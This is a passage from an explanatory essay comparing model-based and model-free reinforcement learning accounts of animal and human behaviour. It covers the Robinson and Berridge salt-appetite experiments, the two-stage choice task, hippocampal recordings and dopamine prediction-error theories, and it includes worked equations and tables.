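The next day the levers came out again, at first without squirts. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no more drawn to the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one, so the injections hadn't just made them more attracted to levers in general. Over 80% of the rats also reacted to the salt lever with the tongue movements and paw licking that a pleasant taste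 produces, although they hadn't yet tasted salt in their new state. When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats liked them. Five days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, they found the lever partly repulsive again, without tasting the solution again.

In a separate group of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. When a rat that was short of salt saw the salt lever, Fos rose by up to ten times in regions involved in motivation. The rise was largest in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and exceeded 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which contains neurons that release dopamine. Salt appetite alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. An apparent rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area often linked to planning, was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). The groups were small because the 21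 rats were spread over four conditions. Fos also shows only that neurons were active, not what they computed.

### Why a stored value fails

Suppose that a squirt of salt is worth −10 to a rat with normal sodium, and that the rat learns the lever's value by TD learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. After 50 pairings, the lever has a value of −9.95. The injections don't change that value. When the lever appears without a squirt, the prediction error raises its value to −8.95, and after ten such appearances it is still −3.47. More appearances would bring the value closer to zero but never above it. The rat would have to taste the salt and like it before finding the lever attractive.

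One possible fix is to include the body's condition in the state, so that the agent stores separate values for "lever while short of salt" and "lever with normal salt". This works for hunger, which an animal has experienced many times. In the discussion under his post *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Beren Millidge agrees that animals may do this but cites the salt experiment as evidence that they must do something more. An agent that has never been short of salt has no experience to learn the first value from. However, Byrnes suggests in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that the rats may sometimes have been mildly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and may have generalized from that. This isn't his main guess, but he thinks it is worth checking.

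Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed another repair, which adjusts the stored value by a factor κ (kappa) for the body's present condition. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the adjusted value is

$$\tilde V(s_t)=r_t+\log\kappa+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the learned reward linked to the signal and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value of what follows. With normal sodium κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the old value stands. In a salt-deprived rat κ is large enough to make the total positive. This fits the behaviour, but Dayan and Berridge point out that it leaves out how the brain does it. It also requires more than a stored value, since κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. Some part of the brain must therefore keep track of which lever leads to salt.

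### Thirsty rats that had to learn

An earlier experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to give the opposite result. As Byrnes describes it, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both the lever and the chain. These rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had earlier received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain in the cage, strongly preferred the lever in the same test. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, meaning that an animal has to experience an outcome in a new bodily state before it works harder for that outcome.

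Both groups had the same training with the lever, so the difference was that the first group didn't know sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat. To plan, an agent has to predict an outcome and know how good that outcome would be now. If it learns how good outcomes are only from past rewards, it can predict an outcome perfectly and still value it wrongly. Robinson and Berridge say that model-based learning should produce failures like the thirsty rats' when the model includes no experience of the new value. By that standard, the rats in the salt experiment did better than an ordinary planner would.

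The finding depends on the drink. When researchers used more dilute sugar water, thirsty rats favoured the lever at once. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that dilute sugar water tastes to a rat like plain water, which these rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

### Dayan and Berridge: predicting the taste

Dayan and Berridge call the salt result model-based. To adapt as they did, the rats had to predict the *identity* of the outcome, a salty taste, as well as how bad it had been. In their account, the value of a situation depends on the present bodily state $m$:

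$$V(s,m)=r(s,m)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s)\,V(s',m)$$

Here $r(s,m)$ is how good situation $s$ is for an animal in bodily state $m$, and $T(s'\mid s)$ is the learned probability that $s'$ comes next. The salt lever gives no reward itself and always leads to salt. Suppose salt is worth −10 to a normal rat and 8 to a salt-deprived one. With no discounting, the lever's value changes from −10 to 8 as soon as $m$ changes. The sugar lever doesn't lead to salt, so its value stays the same.

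Training can supply $T$ but not the 8, as Dayan and Berridge acknowledge. They compare planning to searching a tree whose leaves are outcomes and their values. They say the rats' tree had no leaf for pleasant saltiness, so it would have had to grow one, and that nobody has yet proposed a complete algorithm for this.

The simplest mechanism they consider is Pavlov's *stimulus substitution*, in which the signal comes to activate some of the same sensory regions as the outcome. Pigeons, for example, peck a key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water. If the salt lever activates part of the brain's response to salt, whatever makes salt attractive to a deprived rat could make the lever attractive too, without the rat needing to imagine a sequence of events. An older experiment also counts against elaborate planning. Rats without a neocortex, the outer part of the brain that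 many researchers associate with planning, could still change their response to a salt signal when they first developed a salt appetite.

Dayan and Berridge offer two explanations for the thirsty rats. Instrumental choices, unlike Pavlovian ones, may depend on remembered experience of an outcome. Alternatively, the rats may have had the right value but been unsure of it. This second idea comes from Daw and colleagues. The planning system's estimates become less certain because thirst is new, while the stored values take no account of thirst and stay as certain as before. The rat therefore follows the stored values until it drinks sugar water while thirsty. A Pavlovian prediction doesn't require estimating whether an action causes the outcome, so it may be certain enough to guide behavior immediately.

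They also give a reason to be cautious in interpreting a failed revaluation test. After long training, a rat may no longer predict a particular food, only something like "tasty food", much as someone who smells cooking in the street can get hungry before knowing what the dish is. Such a rat could keep working for a food that now disgusts it, so its behaviour would look model-free even though it was predicting an outcome.

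### Byrnes: a learned forecast and an innate rule

Byrnes explains the salt result with small predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. One of them learns to forecast a salty taste when the lever appears, and it makes the same forecast whether or not the rat is short of salt. The rat's response differs because an innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem follows, roughly, the rule that an expected salty taste is good when the body is short of salt. That circuit supplies the 8 missing from Dayan and Berridge's equation. Evolution would have favored such a circuit because a lack of salt can kill.

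Rats presumably have an innate circuit for thirst too. By Byrnes's account, it didn't help in the other experiment because such forecasts fade quickly. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came the moment it withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. He argues that the idea of pressing the lever didn't produce a strong enough forecast of drinking for the thirst circuit to respond.

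The flap provides some evidence for this. Balleine found that rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever for food but rarely went through the flap to get it. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry did the reverse, pressing slowly but going through the flap often. Lever-pressing therefore required incentive learning, while flap-opening didn't. Both were actions the rats performed to get food, so the result is awkward for an explanation based on the difference between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. The flap may have smelled of food, but Byrnes says a later study tested timing more systematically and also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant consequences.

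Dickinson told a similar story about himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it. He gagged when he put it in his mouth.

Another experiment, by Dickinson and Nicholas in 1983, suggests that rats don't use a salt appetite to choose the action that gets salt. In Byrnes's simplified description, salt water was behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, while the other door opened by itself. For the other rats, the doors were swapped. When the experimenters disconnected the lever and made the rats short of salt, the two groups pressed it equally often. A planner should have pressed more if the lever had previously given access to salt. Both groups did press more if they had tasted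 more salt water in the cage. Byrnes thinks the cage itself had become a signal for salt, which excited the rats, and that they pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to act on.

Byrnes's account covers both the salt and thirst experiments, though he worked it out after seeing the results. The two experiments differ in taste and bodily need as well as in delay, and he allows that the differences in taste and need could be part of the explanation. Results from rats without a neocortex support the idea of an innate circuit below the cortex. But in Byrnes's account the predictors normally work from activity in the cortex, so in those rats they would have needed another source of information.

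Byrnes objects to calling the result model-based because the salt rule is innate. He points out that innate rules and planning with a learned model involve different parts of the brain and different types of neurons. Dayan and Berridge's definition focuses on predicting a salty taste, which the rats did learn to do. The disagreement matters for building a similar machine, because a system that learned an excellent model of salt would still lack the salt rule unless its designers built it in or the system could infer it from experience.

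### Millidge: separate values for separate rewards

Millidge thinks the rats could have adapted without any planning, and that a model-free learner would do the same if it kept separate values for different kinds of reward. His proposal is a relative of the *successor representation*, which Dayan introduced in 1993. Instead of storing how much reward follows an action, an agent using the successor representation stores where the action tends to lead:

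$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

$M(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a visit $k$ steps ahead counting as $\gamma^k$ of a visit. $R(s')$ is the reward in that state. The agent can use TD learning to learn $M$, correcting its predictions of visits instead of reward.

In the two-room example, going Left leads to one visit to the left room, one step ahead, so $M$ is 0.9 for the left room and 0 for the right. The rewards are 10 in the left room and 6 in the right, so Left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. When the agent finds that the left room no longer has a reward, it changes $R$ for that room to 0. Left is then worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the agent goes Right on the first trial. It passes the revaluation test without looking ahead, because it had already calculated where Left leads.

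The shortcut fails if a door leads somewhere new. Suppose that each action first leads to a hallway, and a door in the hallway opens into the room. The rooms are now two steps away, so Left is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and Right is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. The experimenter rebuilds the left hallway so that its door opens into an empty room, then repeatedly places the agent in that hallway and lets it walk through. Back at the starting point, a planner would link Left to the hallway and the hallway to the empty room, and go Right. The agent with the successor representation has updated its predictions for the hallway, but its stored prediction for Left still includes 0.81 of a visit to the old room, so it goes Left. With a learning rate of 0.1, it makes five wasted trips before the value of Left falls to 4.78 and it switches, the same number as the Q-learner made after the change in reward.

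Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, store less than this. They divide reward into types, such as food and water, and use ordinary TD learning to learn a separate value $V_i$ for each one. The agent then combines them according to its present needs:

$$V(s)=\sum_i m_iV_i(s)$$

The weight $m_i$ is how much the animal currently wants reward type $i$. Suppose the salt lever has a stored salt value of 10. When the animal's sodium is normal, the weight for salt is −1, so the lever is worth −10. If the body changes the weight to 0.8, the lever is immediately worth 8. The sugar lever has a stored salt value of 0, so changing the salt weight doesn't affect what it is worth.

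Each $V_i$ summarizes the successor representation by multiplying the predicted visits by one type of reward and adding up the results. This takes less memory. On the six-by-six grid with three types of reward that Millidge and colleagues use as an illustration, the method stores 3 × 36 = 108 values, while a successor representation stores 36 × 36 = 1,296 predictions of visits. But the method is less flexible, because it adjusts at once only when the agent's bodily needs change. If the left room contains water and the agent stops being thirsty, the agent goes Right immediately. If the agent is still thirsty but the water has dried up, the stored water value of Left stays at 9 and the agent has to relearn it by trial, as the Q-learner does. The method also can't explain how a rat comes to avoid one particular food after illness unless that food has a value of its own.

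*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* gives two reasons why planning in the cortex can't fully explain how animals adapt to their needs. First, needs change constantly, so if only planning could keep up with them, the brain's model-free system would spend much of its time pushing for out-of-date goals. Second, insects adapt to hunger without a cortex. The first argument is weaker because an ordinary model-free learner can cope with familiar needs by treating hunger as part of the state, as described above, so changing needs don't by themselves require separate values. The second shows that an animal can adapt without a cortex, but not that rats use the same method as insects.

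The proposal also predicts that different dopamine neurons should signal errors about different types of reward. Millidge and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary test of this on existing recordings from 19 neurons in one monkey that received juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to signals for banana and others more to signals for juice. In rats, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that tasting salt reduced dopamine neurons' activity below normal in rats with enough sodium and strongly increased it in rats short of sodium. The basic Reward Bases equations don't predict this reversal, because the weight $m_i$ affects choices but not prediction errors. Millidge and colleagues say they refine the learning rules to fit particular experiments.

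The thirsty rats are harder for Millidge's account to explain. If pressing the lever leads to sugar water and sugar water counts as water, the lever should have a positive water value. Thirst should increase the weight on that value and make the rats prefer the lever immediately, but they didn't. Millidge could reply that a different system controls lever-pressing, or that the value of water doesn't extend back to the lever press, but the second reply would bring him close to Byrnes. The two accounts already have a lot in common, since the salt weight has to change from negative to positive in a state the rat has never experienced. The rat can't have learned that change from tasting salt in that state, so something innate has to make it.

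Whether separate values count as model-free depends on the definition. Millidge and colleagues use Daw and colleagues' definition, which requires a model-based learner to learn how its actions change the state of the world and to use that knowledge to evaluate them. Millidge and colleagues' agent doesn't do this, so it is model-free by that definition. For Dayan and Berridge, a learner is model-based if it predicts an outcome's identity, and a stored value specifically for salt carries some information about that identity.

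### How to tell them apart

The explanations make different predictions about a longer chain of events. Suppose a light comes on in one corner of a cage, then a lever appears, and then the rat gets a squirt of salt. Rats with normal sodium should learn to avoid both the light and the lever. The experimenter could then make a different change for each of two groups of rats, before giving both groups a salt appetite and showing them the light alone.

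For one group, the experimenter would use a long delay between the light and the salt, but one short enough that normal rats still avoid the light. On Millidge's account, if the salt value extends back far enough in time to make the rats avoid the light, it will also attract them to the light when its weight changes sign. On Byrnes's account, the rats' general sense that the light is bad spans the delay but the forecast of a salty taste doesn't, so the salt circuit has nothing to respond to and the rats keep avoiding the light.

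For the other group, the delay would be short. Before the rats develop a salt appetite, the lever would repeatedly appear without the light and lead to plain water instead of salt. A planner would work out that the light no longer leads to salt. A stored salt value for the light would stay the same, just as the prediction for Left did when the hallway changed.

| Test in a salt-deprived rat | Planning with a learned model | Byrnes's forecast and innate rule | Millidge's separate values |
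|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay between light and salt | Approaches the light | Still avoids the light | Approaches the light |
| Lever now leads to plain water | No special interest in the light | Approaches, unless the light brings the lever's new outcome to mind | Approaches the light |

The planner in the table needs the information that salt is now good. The thirsty rats' planning system apparently lacked the equivalent information about sugar water. If the rats in the long-delay group kept avoiding the light, another possible explanation would be that their planner lacked the information about salt. The experimenter could check this by letting some rats taste salt while salt-deprived, before the test with the light.

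Dayan and Berridge cite experiments from the 1970s that bear on the longer chain. Changing a reward's value immediately affected signals that came directly before it, but had less effect on signals that had only come before another signal. This counts against a planner that follows every chain to its end, and fits an account in which the forecast weakens along the way. Dayan and Berridge also suggest repeating the salt test while interfering with the connections from the prefrontal cortex to the dopamine neurons. If the rats still rushed to the lever, their response wouldn't depend on a plan that reached the dopamine neurons through those connections.

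## The two-stage choice task in people and rats

The salt test works only once per rat. After tasting salt in its new condition, the rat can learn from that experience, so its later behaviour no longer shows whether it is planning or has relearned. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced a task that repeats the revaluation on every trial, to test the theory that the brain has separate model-based and model-free learning systems. People make about two hundred pairs of choices for money. After some rewards, a model-based learner and a model-free learner should make opposite choices on the next trial.

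### Dopamine and the two-system theory

The case for a model-free system in the brain rests largely on evidence about dopamine. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembles the TD error. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes the experiment. The monkeys saw a flash of light and then received a bit of apple or juice. At first the neurons did not respond to the light and fired faster when the reward came. After training they fired in response to the light instead. If the reward then failed to come, their firing dipped.

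The TD rule gives the same three results. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on. Before training, the light has a value of 0, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 − 0 = 1. After training, the light has a value of 1. The error is now 1 when the light comes on, because the monkey expected nothing just before. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If there is no juice, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

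In this theory, dopamine neurons send a single number to the striatum, where it corrects stored values. The number doesn't indicate whether the reward was apple or juice, or what led to it, so it is enough for a Q-learner but not for building a model. Because rats can stop pressing a lever for food that has made them ill, Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that a planning system in the prefrontal cortex works beside the model-free system in the striatum. In their proposal, the system whose values are less uncertain controls the action.

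An action close to the food requires only a short forecast, so the planner should control it for longer. That could explain why Balleine's rats, once full, kept pressing the lever but rarely went through the flap.

If the two systems are separate, the dopamine signal should reflect only the stored values, even in someone whose choices show that they understand the task well. Daw and colleagues tested this in people.

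### One trial and two predictions

Each trial starts with a choice between two Tibetan characters, A and B, which mean nothing to the participants. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, and the chosen one either wins money or pays nothing. A win brings up a picture of a pound coin, and the participant receives 20% of its value. Each of the four options has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning. The 70/30 split stays fixed. Participants know in advance that each character leads mainly to one of the screens, but they have to find out which.

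Suppose someone chooses A, gets the rare transition to blue, picks an option there and wins a reward. A model-free learner credits A with the reward and becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because it has learned that an option on the blue screen is good and B usually leads there.

Say that every estimate stood at 0.5 before the trial, a win counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The winning blue option rises to 0.75. If the model-free learner credits the win directly to the first choice, its value for A also rises to 0.75 and its value for B stays at 0.5. The model-based learner combines the best option on each screen with the chance of getting there:

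$$Q_{MB}(A)=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.75=0.575$$
$$Q_{MB}(B)=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.75=0.675$$

After a common transition both learners react in the same way, so the rare ones tell them apart:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to repeat the first choice | Tends to repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
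| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

To allow for people who do some of each, Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture:

$$Q(a)=w\,Q_{MB}(a)+(1-w)\,Q_{MF}(a)$$

Here $w$ is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. In the example, the mixture favours B only if $w$ is above about 0.71. Someone with a $w$ of 0.39 would value A at 0.68 and B at 0.57, and would probably choose A again. (The model treats the higher value as more likely to win the choice, not certain to.)

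### The first results

Seventeen people did 201 trials each in a brain scanner. On average they repeated a first choice more often after a reward, as a model-free learner would. But the effect of the reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a model-based learner. Both effects were highly significant for the group, but the first was clearly positive in only 14 of the 17 people and the second in only 10.

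The median $w$ was 0.39, with the middle half of the participants between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixture fitted the choices better than either learner alone. Another setting controlled how the model-free learner credits the first choice. It ranged from counting only the final reward, as in the example above, to counting only the value of the option chosen on the second screen, as in the simplest TD learning. The median was 0.57, so people seemed to do some of both.

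The scans measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in the ventral striatum. Daw and colleagues expected the signal there to match a purely model-free prediction error, but it fitted better when the predictions included some model-based value. People whose choices were more model-based also tended to have more model-based signals. This counts against a model-free system that learns independently of the planner. Daw and colleagues suggested that the planner may help train the stored values, much as simulated trials do in Dyna, so a habit could reflect earlier planning.

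The scanner can't isolate dopamine, since activity in the striatum also reflects input from the cortex and local neurons. A more direct test in the same experiment also gave weak evidence. At the start of a trial, the signal reflected whether the last trial was rewarded, but on average it didn't depend significantly on the last transition. Critics have since argued that flaws in analyses of this kind probably produced the apparent mixture, and their own analysis found no evidence of model-free prediction errors in the region. The scans therefore cast doubt on the original account of the striatum without establishing that its signal is a mixture.

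### Magic carpets and muddled models

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, of the University of Zurich, began using the task to study habits. In their first experiment, rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice in ways that neither model-based nor model-free learning could explain, and they concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. They tried again with a story that explained the rare transitions. They recall in an online essay that they expected this to reduce confusion, but were surprised when the signs of model-free learning vanished.

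Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, gave one group a story about magic carpets and another a story about spaceships. The carpet riders were musicians who flew to one of two mountains to play for genies, and a carpet usually landed on its own mountain but the wind sometimes forced it onto the other. The probabilities were the same as in the original task. They compared the fitted weights with those of the original participants and with a much larger repeat by Kool and colleagues (2016):

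| Version | People | Median $w$ | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Repeat by Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00–0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 21 | 0.76 | 0.56–0.84 |
| Spaceship | 24 | 0.79 | 0.51–0.85 |

The story groups were small, but the difference was large. Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners that had the wrong model. One used a model in which a particular character on the first screen brought bad luck on the second. Another learned quickly after common transitions, with a learning rate of 0.8, and slowly after rare ones, with a rate of 0.2. Neither did any model-free learning, yet the standard analysis classified both as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning.

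The second planner shows how this happens. If every estimate again starts at 0.5, a reward after a common transition raises the rewarded option to 0.9, which puts the chosen character 0.16 ahead of the other. A reward after a rare transition raises the rewarded option only to 0.6, which puts the chosen character 0.04 behind. On average across the two types of transition, a reward makes the planner more likely to repeat its choice, and this average effect counts as model-free learning in the analysis.

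Feher da Silva and Hare also found signs in people's real choices that they were using wrong models of the task. In the spaceship task, some first-stage displays looked different but meant the same thing. A model-free learner credits a reward to the display it saw, so the reward should have influenced people's next choice more if the same display returned than if an equivalent one appeared. The influence was about the same in both cases. In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* (2019), they conclude that people's choices show little, if any, model-free influence once the instructions are detailed enough.

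Not all later results support that conclusion. A group in Madrid gave the magic carpet instructions to 59 students and found a mixture again, with a significantly lower $w$ than in Zurich. Leaving out the students who failed a comprehension test made no real difference. For another group of 59, the options stayed in the same place on the screen, so the same choice always needed the same hand movement. Reward had a somewhat stronger direct effect on these students, though the evidence for the difference was weak.

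Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) gave people a version of the task without first explaining its structure. Their choices were mostly model-free at first, and only a minority became model-based through experience. Explaining the structure then made the group much more model-based. This agrees with Feher da Silva and Hare that instructions have a strong effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people plan by default, because people can't plan with a model they don't yet have and seem to do something else until they have one.

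Results from the task still vary. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), people with alcohol use disorder had a mean $w$ of 0.63. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found no evidence of model-based planning in patients with brain damage or in healthy people, although all of them did better than chance. The patients with ventromedial damage planned worse than the others in a board game, Four-in-a-Row, but the two-stage task didn't detect this difference.

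Kool and colleagues argue in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that a planner earns little more than a model-free learner in the original task, partly because the chances of payment differ so little between options. This small advantage may be one reason for the variation. When they changed the task so that planning earned more, people planned more. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, also found that the balance between planning and model-free learning depends on what the environment demands. A person's $w$ is therefore not a fixed proportion of two systems in the brain.

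### Habits without stored values

The direct, or model-free, effect of reward in the task doesn't behave like a habit, although researchers often treat it as a measure of one. Longer practice should strengthen habits, but in one experiment it made choices more model-based. People with a stronger model-free effect are also no more likely to keep responding for an outcome they no longer want.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argue that a habit doesn't need a stored value at all. In their theory, doing something in a situation makes the animal more likely to do it there again, whatever the result. A simple form of the rule is

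$$H(a)\leftarrow H(a)+\alpha\,[\,c(a)-H(a)\,]$$

where $H(a)$ is the strength of the habit and $c(a)$ is 1 if the animal has just taken action $a$ and 0 if it has taken another. The formula has no term for reward. A goal-directed system starts the behaviour because it wants the food, and repetition does the rest. With α at 0.1, the habit of pressing a lever has a strength of 0.65 after ten presses and 0.99 after fifty. If the food then becomes disgusting, the strength stays the same, so a well-trained rat keeps pressing. The Q-learner fails in the same way because of an outdated value, but this rat has no value to be outdated.

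The original two-stage data fit the idea of value-free habits. People tended to repeat their last first-stage choice apart from any effect of reward, and this was the most statistically certain result in the analysis. But such a habit can't explain why they repeated the choice more often after a reward. Explaining that requires a model-free value, a muddled model or some other process that responds to reward. If value-free habits explain the repetition and muddled models explain the effect of reward, model-free learning isn't needed to explain behavior in the task.

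Some researchers had suggested that people use a model to pick whole sequences of actions, which can look model-free because the person repeats a rewarded pair of choices as a unit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports experiments that distinguish this from model-free learning, and it found that people both choose sequences and learn model-free values.

Byrnes's account also has no separate model-free controller for habits, but it keeps the stored value and attaches it to the thought of the action.

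Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn object to dividing learning into model-based and model-free. They argue that people's learning draws on several processes, such as working memory and attention, and that sorting them all into two categories hides their differences. Even a model-free learner needs to know which features of a situation matter. In the two-stage task, it has to credit a win to the character and ignore which side of the screen the character was on, which already requires some knowledge of how the task works. A single weight is also ambiguous, because a person can have a low $w$ through poor planning or through a strong response to reward, and a drug or an illness might change one without the other.

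### Rats at a fork

Unlike people, rats can't be told about a task, but their brains are easier to record from in detail. Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. By recording enough of them, researchers can work out where the rat is from the activity alone.

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish decoded position from the brain activity of rats running through mazes with T-shaped junctions. When a rat paused at a junction, the decoded position moved ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other. It moved forward much more than back along the path the rat had just taken, so it wasn't just a replay of the last few seconds. This is close to what a planner should do, and the order also fits Byrnes's claim that the brain considers plans in sequence.

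The recordings show that the hippocampus represents places the rat might go. They don't show that the rat works out how good each place is, or that the activity affects its decision. Later recordings have the same limitation:

- In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021), activity in both regions predicted which way a rat would turn while it was still on the shared stem of the maze.
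- *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (2022) found that cells active in the start box, before the rat set off, tended to belong to the routes it would take to and from the food.
- In mice looking for water, Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, found that hippocampal neurons distinguished between overlapping routes.

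A rat that had already decided where to go, using some other part of its brain, could produce all three results.

In 2017, Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody built a two-stage task for rats and switched off the hippocampus to find out whether it contributes to the rats' choices. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) describes the same task. The rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One of them opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and the other choice port does the reverse. The rat then pokes whichever outcome port opened, so all its planning goes into the first choice. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and these probabilities swap from time to time without warning.

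The trained rats behaved mostly like planners. If they got water after a rare transition, they tended to switch choices. The experimenters then infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* recounts that silencing either region made the rats' choices less model-based. This is stronger evidence that these regions contribute to planning than a recording would be, because the experimenters changed brain activity and saw behaviour change as a result. The hippocampus result was somewhat surprising, since earlier experiments had repeatedly found that animals with a damaged hippocampus could still plan.

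The 2022 study recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex and briefly disrupted it. Neurons there carried information about the value of the outcome ports, but this information didn't directly drive the next choice. Other parts of the brain seemed to use it to learn from the reward. Losing a region like this can impair planning even if the machinery that does the planning is intact, because plans get worse when the brain stops updating the values they rely on.

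The evidence from people supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes an experiment in which healthy people who planned more in the two-stage task also relied more on a map-like memory for places. The link was much weaker in patients with hippocampal damage.

### Whether dopamine carries information from a model

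Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that raising people's dopamine made their choices in the two-stage task more model-based. If dopamine trained only a model-free system, raising it should have made their choices more model-free. The result doesn't show how dopamine has this effect, since dopamine also affects abilities that planning requires, such as working memory.

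Dopamine may help to build the model. *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (2017) studied how animals learn that one neutral event follows another when neither brings a reward. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the transition between the two events stopped the animals from learning the connection. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, therefore proposed that dopamine signals errors in predicting sensations as well as rewards, which would mean that dopamine signals are no longer evidence for a purely model-free system.

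Dopamine neurons compare rewards with expectations, which a model could also supply. Marta Blanco-Pozo, Thomas Akam and colleagues tested this in 2024 with mice in a two-stage task. The dopamine signal reflected values that the mice could only have inferred from the structure of the task. Rewards affected the mice's later choices, but activating or inhibiting the dopamine neurons at the end of a trial did not. The mice apparently used the reward as information about which side was currently good, without needing dopamine to reinforce what they had just done.

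There is another puzzle about dopamine in well-trained animals. As they run toward a reward they know is there, dopamine in the striatum often climbs steadily. An ordinary TD learner should have nothing left to correct by then. Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that the climb is a prediction error in which a planner helps to set the target:

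$$\delta=r+\gamma\,[\,kV_{MB}(s')+(1-k)V_{TD}(s')\,]-V_{TD}(s)$$

The planner's value for the next position is $V_{MB}(s')$, the stored values are $V_{TD}$, and $k$ is the weight given to the planner's value. Only stored values appear after the minus sign, because the error is used to correct them. Suppose a reward of 1 lies at the end of a corridor, the stored values are still 0, γ is 0.9 and $k$ is 0.5. The error is 0.16 when the animal moves to a position ten steps from the reward, 0.27 at five steps and 0.41 at one step. It rises all the way along the corridor, even though every step matches the planner's predictions. The rise flattens as the stored values approach the planner's values.

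That matches recordings from mice in which the climb shrank over long training, well after their behaviour had settled. In rats, a reward at one location also increased the climb on the next visit, even when the rat arrived by a different route. A simple TD learner would have updated values only along the route it had taken. In simulations, stored values were learned faster with the planner than without it. But Priestley and Akam fitted their theory to existing results, and they assume a planner that knows the distance to the goal without explaining how the brain computes that distance. Silencing the connection from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons would test the theory, since they predict that this would abolish the climb.

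Some researchers doubt that dopamine signals a prediction error. A rival theory, ANCCR, holds that dopamine prompts the animal to look back for the causes of an important event. The Transmitter reports that ANCCR outperformed the classic TD account in eleven experiments, though defenders of TD say an adjusted model explains most of the same data. Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to a cue fell when these rewards came without warning, but not when another cue preceded them. TD models could explain this result, but ANCCR couldn't. The TD error is still a serious account of dopamine, but the evidence that this error draws on a model makes it much harder to infer a separate model-free system from dopamine recordings.

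### Several algorithms for the same choices

The two-stage experiments give good evidence that people and rats use knowledge of where their actions usually lead. The experiments tell us much less about which learning algorithm people and rats use, because quite different algorithms can produce the same choices.

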